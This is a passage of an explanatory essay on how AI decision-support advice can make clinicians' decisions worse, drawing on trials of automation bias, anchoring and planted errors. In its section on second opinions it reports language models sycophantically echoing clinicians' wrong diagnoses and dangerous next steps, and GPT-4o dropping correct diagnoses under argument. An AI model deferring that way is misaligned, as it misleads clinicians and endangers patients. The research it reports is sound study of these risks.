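# When AI advice makes clinicians' decisions worse, and how to weigh that against the average gain

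## What does it mean for AI advice to make a clinician's decision worse?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. Older systems mostly deliver a fixed output, such as a risk score or a guideline reminder. Clinicians now also consult large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that give written answers to questions in ordinary language. In many studies, clinicians who have this advice make better decisions on average than those who don't, but some of them change a right decision to a wrong one. The average alone doesn't show how often this happens or whether it harms patients.

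Some tools are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Others, such as OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and Doximity Ask, draw on the biomedical literature, and many cite it (Hunton, The and Ilgen, *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, 2026). The best usage figures are for OpenEvidence. Its monthly users among American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. It also reports that about 70 percent of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical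 topics, where a surgeon is presumably less able to spot a bad answer.

Surveys show that fewer physicians use AI to inform clinical decisions than use it for any purpose. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72 percent of physicians used at least one AI application, but that includes software for writing notes and billing. Only 39 percent used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17 percent for help with diagnosis. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* found that a quarter of the 1,005 British general practitioners surveyed in January 2025 used generative AI at work. Of those, 27 percent used it to suggest a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), or about 7 percent of the whole sample.

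### A plan changed for the worse

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of test cases from questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe infusion reaction five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her skin turned blue, her blood pressure and heart rate swung, and she had a rash and shaking chills. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue treatment.

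Suppose her doctor plans to cancel the dose, speak to the oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. This is close to the better of two model answers that Wu and colleagues print. The doctor then checks the plan with a chatbot and gets the weaker answer, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recommends going ahead with the infusion at a reduced rate, with a steroid and antihistamines beforehand, on the grounds that she has no alternatives and wishes to continue. The answer looks careful, with an infusion time, a schedule for checking her vital signs and a warning that a second reaction could be worse, and the doctor reinstates the dose.

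The doctor in this story is imaginary, but the answer and the kind of question are real. Cancelling or giving the dose is an *actionable decision*, a clinical choice that changes the patient's care, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug, or referring or discharging the patient. An opinion about how likely a second reaction is does not count until somebody acts on it. The *unaided decision* is what the clinician decides, or would have decided, without the AI's advice. *Adoption* means that the final decision follows the AI's recommendation, wholly or in part. The doctor's change of mind is a *worsened decision*, one that is right unaided and wrong after the advice. A *corrected decision* changes from wrong to right.

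Take 100 imaginary cases in which somebody has recorded the decision both without and with advice.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 60 | 8 (worsened) | 68 |
| Wrong unaided | 20 (corrected) | 12 | 32 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 68 to 80. That gain of 12 is the *net effect*, the 20 corrected decisions minus the 8 worsened ones. The change in average accuracy shows only this net effect, not that the clinician would have made better decisions for eight patients without the advice.

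The tool worsened 8 of the 68 decisions the clinicians had right unaided (about 12 percent) and corrected 20 of the 32 they had wrong (about 62 percent). If those rates held for an expert who gets 95 cases in 100 right unaided, the tool would worsen about 11 decisions and correct about 3. Experts may well be harder to mislead, so the rates probably would not hold exactly. But a net gain measured in one group of clinicians does not automatically carry over to a group with different unaided accuracy.

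The table assumes that someone can judge which decisions are right. Wu and colleagues had three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rate each possible action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or more belong in the plan, actions rated 3 or less do not, and those in between are uncertain. A clinician who switches from one uncertain option to another has neither corrected nor worsened the decision. The 100 cases had 4,249 rated actions, about 42 each, so a single consultation can correct the choice of drug and worsen the follow-up. Whether that counts as one worsened decision, or as none because the plan improved overall, depends on whether the researchers count individual actions or whole plans.

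### Errors and injuries

An *error of commission* is doing or recommending something that should not be done, and an *error of omission* is failing to do or recommend something that should. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, who needs a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain or ordering an advanced scan would be an error of commission, while forgetting to give that advice would be an error of omission.

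The melanoma doctor made an error of commission, which is probably what most people picture when they think of bad AI advice. Omissions are easier to overlook because an incomplete answer can look complete. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 medical search tools, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors in the advice. They acknowledge that their scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so the true share may be lower. Still, an omission makes a decision worse when a clinician who meant to order a necessary test copies a plan that leaves it out, even if everything in the plan is true.

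Either kind of error can occur without injuring the patient. The woman with melanoma might tolerate her next infusion well, but the decision to give it would still have been wrong. *Potential harm* is the injury that expert reviewers judge an error could cause if someone acted on it. An *adverse event* is an injury that a patient suffers as a result of care.

A clinician can adopt potentially harmful advice without the patient coming to harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise. Clinicians there could press a button for advice from GPT-4o. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug (54 cases), followed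 by the omission of a critical possible diagnosis (37). In 67 of the 115 consultations, the clinician appeared to have adopted the recommendation, and follow-up found no patient who had come to harm from it.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites these results as proof that high average performance obscured "tail harm", meaning rare but serious failures. That claim is too strong, because the paper also reports that follow-up found no harm to patients. The Kenyan review shows that clinicians followed potentially harmful advice, but it can neither establish nor rule out that patients were hurt, since a rare injury might not appear in only 67 consultations.

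Whether a response counts as potentially harmful also depends on who is judging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health had earlier audited 100 random cases from the early deployment of the same version of the tool and found no unsafe responses. The later review rated 7.8 percent of responses unsafe. At that rate, 100 random cases would contain no unsafe responses only about three times in ten thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. Either the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of what is unsafe, or they were looking at different sorts of consultation.

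### How advice fails

The melanoma case is an example of adopting wrong advice. One common explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Adopting wrong advice makes a decision worse only if the clinician was right to begin with. In the Kenyan review, the clinicians' notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 consultations before any advice arrived. Some of the 67 adopted recommendations may have replaced one unsafe plan with another, so 67 is not a count of worsened decisions.

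Clinicians can also reject correct advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American physicians wrote management plans, some of them using a chatbot. The physicians scored better with the chatbot on average, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot.

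*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial at the same Kenyan clinics, found something similar in ordinary practice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 consultations in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and clinicians did not follow it in 232. Since only 82 pieces of advice fell short of that rating, clinicians must have not followed sound advice at least 150 times. In the 100-case table, such refusals are among the 12 decisions that were wrong both times. They are missed corrections and may harm patients, but the advice did not make the decisions worse. The distinction matters in practice because a warning that makes clinicians more suspicious of the tool could reduce worsened decisions while increasing missed corrections.

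The remaining possibility is that sound advice leads a clinician to change a correct plan for a worse one. Suppose a doctor plans the standard treatment for the urinary infection above. The chatbot confirms the plan and adds, correctly, that fever and flank pain would call for emergency assessment. The patient has neither, but the doctor is now uneasy and sends her to the emergency department. Wu and colleagues list this among the inappropriate actions for such a case. The decision is now worse, but someone auditing the chatbot's answers would find nothing wrong. To detect this, researchers have to record the clinician's decision before and after the advice, as well as whether the advice was correct.

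### Study designs

The most direct way to fill in the four cells of the table is a before-and-after study, in which a clinician answers a case, sees the advice and answers the same case again. The first answer is a slightly artificial substitute for the unaided decision, since a clinician who knows that help is coming may try less hard, but it lets researchers count worsened decisions one by one. This requires the same clinician to answer the same case both times. In the study by Wu and colleagues, each physician worked both with and without AI but on different cases, so the results give an average effect and can't be used to fill in the table.

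A randomised trial compares clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who don't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but no physician in such a trial answers the same case both with and without the AI.

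In a planted-error trial, researchers insert known mistakes into the AI's advice to see whether clinicians catch them. Sánchez reviews one such trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The AI's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and no deliberate errors for the other. The group that received the errors reasoned less accurately. This design isolates the effect of wrong advice well, but it cannot measure how often wrong advice occurs in practice, because the researchers set the error rate. When both groups have the AI, it also cannot detect cases where sound advice disrupted a clinician's plan.

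Some studies in live clinics, like the Kenyan record review, have experts compare the notes from before and after the advice. Others randomise clinicians and then track how their patients do. In the later Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers (clinicians with a three-year diploma), about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. Patients care about such outcomes, but researchers seldom collect them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning judged the AI by what happened to patients.

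## Why can advice pull a clinician away from a correct decision?

A clinician who abandons a correct decision because of wrong advice has given the advice too much weight in that case. Sometimes this is carelessness, but it can also be a sensible response to a tool that is usually right. Telling clinicians to be more careful only helps when carelessness is the problem.

### Automation bias

Automation bias starts when a clinician uses the tool's output in place of their own search. They read the advice, see nothing obviously wrong with it and don't go back to the scan or the notes.

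In *Do as AI say*, published before chatbots were common, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) studied how physicians respond to wrong advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

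Radiologists were about 40 percent more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 percent. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. So some of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to advice of any kind, and a physician who claims to distrust AI may still be misled by it.

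Individual physicians varied a lot in how they responded to the two wrong suggestions. Among the radiologists, 28 percent rejected both and another 28 percent accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17 percent rejected both and 42 percent accepted both.

The experiment can't show how often wrong advice made a decision worse, because every X-ray came with advice. Some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have missed the right one anyway. The scoring was also generous, since a physician who rejected a wrong suggestion got full credit even if their own diagnosis was wrong too.

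In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. The percentage matters because one common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, and with fewer the test can give a false negative.

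In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25 percent threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. These switches therefore worsened more decisions than they corrected, even though the experts' mean error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. A tool can make clinicians' estimates more accurate on average while making the decisions based on those estimates slightly worse.

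The study has no group that repeated the task without AI. Pathologists disagree about tumour cell percentages, and an expert who estimates 24 percent one week might well say 27 percent two weeks later, so some of the 38 losses and some of the 29 gains would probably have happened without any advice.

### Anchoring and looking for confirmation

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or diagnosis one sees and adjust too little. It can lead a clinician to look for signs that fit the suggested diagnosis and overlook signs that don't. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" next to an X-ray may study the cloudy patch at the base of the lung without checking the top, where a small collapse is easy to miss. Gaube and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiment, but they did not test it.

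To estimate how much the AI's figure influenced the experts' final answers, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each answer as a weighted mix of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, so the two counted almost equally.

A clinician can change her decision by giving the AI's answer partial weight, even if she doesn't accept it outright. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 40. If she gives the AI's figure 45 percent of the weight, her final estimate is 29. That is still closer to her original estimate than to the AI's, but it is above the 25 percent threshold, so her decision changes from correct to incorrect.

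The weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show bias, because it could reflect sensible averaging rather than anchoring. Averaging two independent estimates is often the best thing to do, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about half is rational for good advice, although people usually give other people's advice a weight of only about 30 percent. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, although less strongly.

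A better test of anchoring is to vary whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment. If they anchor on what they see first, they should do worse when the advice comes first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment that found this effect in trainee teachers. The participants were not clinicians, but the experiment does separate the effect of the advice's timing from the effect of its content.

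Clinicians can also look for confirmation of their own opinion. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion study in pathology, treated it as a sign of confirmation bias when experts relied more on AI estimates that were closer to their own. This tendency protects clinicians who are right from advice that is far off, but it leaves those who are wrong more open to advice that is wrong in a similar way.

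### Fluent explanations

A written explanation can make a wrong answer convincing without containing anything false. It lists some features and their meaning. The reader confirms that the features are there and feels that they have checked the conclusion too.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study, from Columbia University and several other institutions, in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI). An image-recognition model suggested a diagnosis for each photograph. Participants saw the suggestion with either just a confidence score or one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a set of similar images, or a few sentences written by a language model.

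In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Its advice came in four formats, of which written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6 points for the AI's suggestion alone.

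One of the photographs showed an irregular but benign mole that the AI had labelled a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A lay reader could see this but had no way of knowing that benign moles can be lopsided too. The language model explained whatever diagnosis the image model produced, so an articulate explanation was no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

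In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI's suggestion was right in about four cases out of five. Right suggestions helped the physicians a good deal, while wrong ones had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In the Columbia article, Xu interprets this to mean that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

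That may be right, but the physicians' resistance is less impressive than it sounds. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct in only 11.5 percent of cases. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. They also ignored a lot of good advice. They would have scored about 80 percent by copying the AI every time, but they scored 33 percent with their first choice, or about 60 percent if any of their three diagnoses counted. Many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their first choice, where a wrong one barely lowers the score.

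The comparison with students has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI did. A student who didn't know the answers would meet that definition without having copied anything.

The timing of the advice mattered for physicians too. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order, so it didn't reveal this difference.

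### Why physicians held steady in one study and not in others

Wrong advice worsened the decisions of radiologists in Gaube's study, even though they were reading chest X-rays, their own speciality. It also worsened physicians' decisions in the planted-error trial that Sánchez reviews, although they had trained in the use of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with earlier findings about physicians outside dermatology.

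The most likely explanation is that the physicians in the skin experiment would have given few correct answers without the advice, so there were few for it to change. Gaube's physicians could also go wrong more easily, because they only had to agree with a diagnosis already on the screen, while Xu's had to type one in.

Expertise does seem to make some difference, though. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The residents chose between options such as a biopsy and routine screening. Among residents in their first three years, 77 percent of choices were right when the estimate was sound and 45 percent when it was deliberately wrong. Among senior residents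 who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 91 and 89 percent.

This study was small, with ten residents in each group, and involved no real patients. It still suggests that advice can mislead without being eloquent, since the junior residents saw only a percentage and a statement of what it meant.

Explanations can help specialists on balance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent when it also explained them. But 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations, although some of that could be chance. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. When confidence rises without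 accuracy, clinicians become surer of their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Strong and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty displays. Of these, 38 reported benefits, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

### The cost of checking

A clinician who doubts the advice has to check it, which takes time away from other patients. If checking is slow and the advice looks plausible, the clinician can be tempted to accept it unchecked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify.

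One of Gaube's X-rays shows how advice can mislead a clinician. Physicians did badly on it with either kind of advice, and the researchers think overlapping ribs may have looked like a lung nodule. Adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image should have revealed the real problems, which included a broken rib and a small collapsed lung. The image viewer had tools for both, but using them took longer than agreeing with the advice.

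Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. The revised answers in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but the errors varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance.

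Relying on the AI more when time is short isn't necessarily a mistake. Time pressure raised the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI was most useful when the experts had the least time to check it, which is also when they were most exposed to its mistakes. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients waiting and lets a doctor choose which cases to spend more time on.

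*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* found that experts under time pressure followed the AI more overall, but whether they followed it depended less on how close its figure was to their own. A clinician with a firm and correct opinion would normally resist advice that is far off, and time pressure removed some of that resistance.

### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70 percent of cases, a tool does so in 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times, with the tool right in 27 and the clinician right in 7. If the clinician cannot tell which disagreements the tool has wrong, the best policy is to defer every time, which corrects 27 decisions and worsens 7. Being more vigilant in general could save some of the 7 only by also rejecting the tool's advice in some of the 27 cases where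 it is right.

In the skin experiment, the AI was right about 83 percent of the photographs. Lay participants were right about 76 percent with its help, so they would have scored higher by always following it.

A tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular case. Xu and colleagues noticed that their AI tended to do poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. A clinician who has learned to trust a tool on ordinary patients will also trust it on an unusual one, where the tool is weaker and the clinician's own judgment matters more. Sánchez describes an experiment on mammograms in which the AI's suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong in 12 of the next 40 cases, and the readers' accuracy fell. That sequence resembles how trust builds up and then fails in practice. But to tell how much of the fall comes from learned trust and how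 much from the wrong suggestions themselves, the experiment would need some readers who skip the initial run of correct suggestions.

Clinicians often have some sense that a piece of advice is wrong. Physicians in Gaube's experiment were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. The radiology residents' median confidence was 4 out of 5 in the sound risk estimates and 2 in the misleading ones. Junior residents were less suspicious than their seniors, rating their confidence in the misleading estimates at 3, and often followed them anyway. Some people therefore follow advice they partly distrust, perhaps because they trust themselves even less, so blind faith doesn't fully explain these errors.

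### When the second opinion is an echo

A colleague's agreement is reassuring because the colleague could have disagreed. Suppose a clinician is 70 percent sure of a diagnosis and consults an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time and, when the clinician is wrong, makes the same mistake one time in ten. If the adviser agrees, the clinician can be about 95 percent sure. If the adviser only repeats what the clinician says, agreement adds no information, and the clinician should remain 70 percent sure.

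Language models fall somewhere between these two. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran the models in 21 variants, differing mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant answered every case 20 times from the case description alone, and 20 times with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps added. They told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

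When the model was given the clinician's list, the two had at least three diagnoses in common in 93.5 percent of runs, up from 65.8 percent without it. They shared at least three next steps in 53.8 percent of runs, up from 20.3 percent. The lists came from experts and always included the right diagnosis, so copying them usually helped. The models named the right diagnosis 20 percentage points more often with the lists, but Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of that gain came from better reasoning and how much from repeating the list.

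The researchers then removed the correct diagnosis from the lists and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. On average, the models named the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than they did with no list. For GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan tool in the record review, the drop was 29.8 points. Of the steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent at least once in 20 runs and 30 percent in more than half of the runs. A variant of Gemini 3 Pro repeated only 11 percent at least once. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

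A chatbot can repeat a clinician's mistaken guess, and she can take the reply as confirmation. Suppose a doctor sees a patient whose chest pain and breathlessness are caused by a clot in the lung. She suspects a strained muscle, but on her own she would order a scan to rule out a clot. She describes the case to a chatbot and mentions the strained muscle. The chatbot lists a strained muscle as the most likely cause and recommends painkillers and rest. She treats this as an independent second opinion, although it reflects her own hunch, and wrongly cancels the scan.

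If she had already decided to send the patient home, the echo would have been a missed correction instead.

The doctor would have trouble noticing this, because the chatbot's reply presents her suggestion as the result of its own analysis. Arguing with it wouldn't necessarily help. When Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the right one 97 percent of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering did so only 6 to 7 percent of the time, but they also switched only about a quarter of the time when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis.

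Busy doctors don't type lists as polished as those in a medical journal. But Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o lists that practising clinicians had written for a different set of cases, and the share of runs with three or more diagnoses in common rose from 8 to 79 percent. No one in the study read the model's answers, so it is an inference that the doctor would cancel the scan.

### Which mechanisms have direct evidence

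Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms on clinicians. Clinicians give more wrong answers after wrong advice than after right advice, and pathologists rely more on an AI's estimate when they are under time pressure. Experts also change correct judgments after seeing an AI's mistake, although we can't tell from the pathology study how many they would have changed anyway. The evidence that physicians defer more when they see advice first is weaker, because it depends on a measure that doesn't distinguish deference from not knowing the answer.

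Sánchez classes fluency as an untested cause of automation bias. The skin experiment partly tests this, since it randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation, but written explanations differ from heat maps in content as well as style. Isolating fluency would require giving clinicians the same reasons in polished and in clumsy prose. The ideas that clinicians look for signs that fit the advice, and that a run of good advice makes them less vigilant, are also inferences in these studies.

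None of these experiments gave clinicians a treatment plan with a necessary step missing. This is a serious gap because omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in language models' advice. Clinicians can't weigh or doubt a recommendation that isn't there, so what researchers have learned about resisting wrong answers may not apply to omissions.

It is also unclear how strongly any of this affects decisions in ordinary care. In a randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of physicians who had its help with the notes of those who didn't. They could not reliably tell the notes apart. Wholesale copying would probably have shown up in this comparison, but a few changed decisions among many consultations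 might not have.

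## How far does performance fall when the AI is wrong?

In the planted-error trial of 44 physicians, the group whose AI advice contained mistakes scored about 14 percentage points lower than the group whose AI advice was sound. Because both groups had AI advice, this difference doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. A Spanish simulation comes closer to measuring that, because the researchers recorded what the AI would have advised even when the doctor couldn't see it.

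### Three planted errors in six cases

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran the planted-error trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician.

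The researchers gave 22 physicians GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

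For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The best top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while every other item earned at most one. An earlier registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), assigned only two points to the top diagnosis. With the heavier weighting, the overall score depends largely on the top diagnosis, so the two results below are not independent evidence.

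| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures and intervals come from the preprint. The raw gap is one group's average minus the other's. An adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what the difference would be if the groups were alike in certain other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and with 22 physicians in each, one group can easily end up with slightly abler members. Here the adjustment made both gaps larger, which suggests that the physicians with flawed advice had somewhat of an advantage by chance and that the raw gaps understated their loss.

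The averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the fall in the cases with errors was twice the adjusted average gap, or about 28 points for the diagnostic score and 37 for the top diagnosis. The raw averages imply that physicians still scored about 62 percent for their top diagnosis when the advice contained an error, so many of them either caught the error or never read it.

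This doubling could overstate the loss caused by flawed advice, because a physician who noticed one mistake may have gone on to distrust sound advice and done worse on the cases without errors too. It could also understate the loss among physicians who read the flawed advice. Their scores probably fell by more than the average, which includes physicians who ignored GPT-4o and so could not be misled by it.

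### Lost help and induced error

Suppose a physician would score 70 percent on a case alone, 85 percent with sound AI advice and 60 percent with flawed advice. The gap between sound and flawed advice is 25 points, of which 15 are benefit she missed and 10 are harm from the flawed advice. The trial measured the gap between sound and flawed advice, but it had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of that gap was missed benefit and how much was harm.

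One copy of the trial's registration labels the physicians who received sound AI advice the "No Intervention group", which could mislead readers into thinking that these physicians had no AI.

How much of the gap is lost help depends on how much sound advice helps, and other trials give very different estimates of that. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, 58 physicians trained in AI completed up to six cases each. Those with a language model averaged 71.4 percent and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If sound advice helped that much in the planted-error trial, physicians without AI would have scored about 57 percent. Physicians with flawed advice seem to have scored roughly the same on the cases with planted errors, so the whole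 gap could come from losing the help of sound advice.

By contrast, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the American trial of 50 physicians mentioned earlier, found that access to GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points (95 percent interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8). If sound advice helped as little in the planted-error trial, nearly all of the 28-point fall would be induced error.

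Neither figure is directly comparable. Physicians with AI averaged 71.4 percent in the earlier Pakistani trial and 84.9 percent with sound advice in the later one, so the cases, the marking or the physicians must have differed. Still, the two calculations show that the planted-error result is compatible with anything from almost no induced error to a great deal. The preprint's conclusion that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias" therefore goes further than the design allows. The trial does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

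Because the researchers set the error rate, the trial also doesn't show how much performance would fall in everyday use. If one recommendation in twenty were wrong, rather than half, and physicians responded in the same way, the average loss would be about 1.4 points instead of 14. The loss would be larger if physicians became less vigilant because mistakes were rare. Finding the error rate at which the losses would cancel the gains requires a comparison with unaided physicians as well as a realistic error rate. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases, but gave the errors to both groups to test a safeguard.

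Planted errors may also fall on different cases from natural ones. The researchers took cases on which sound advice was available and made it wrong. A model's own mistakes are probably more common on hard or misleading cases, which physicians may well get wrong too. That leaves fewer correct decisions for wrong advice to change. To count them, researchers need to know how physicians decide those same cases without the advice.

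### Sharing an error and adopting it

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service, who each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. A version of GPT-4o played the patients, drawing on 40 difficult written cases. It answered the doctors' questions and gave simple examination findings, but no laboratory or scan results.

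In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor had help from the Medsys AI-Clinical Assistant, which also ran on GPT-4o models and could search more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, with suggestions for questions and examinations. In the other 120 consultations, the assistant generated its diagnoses in the background, but the doctor couldn't see them. Doctors were not allowed other diagnostic aids in either condition.

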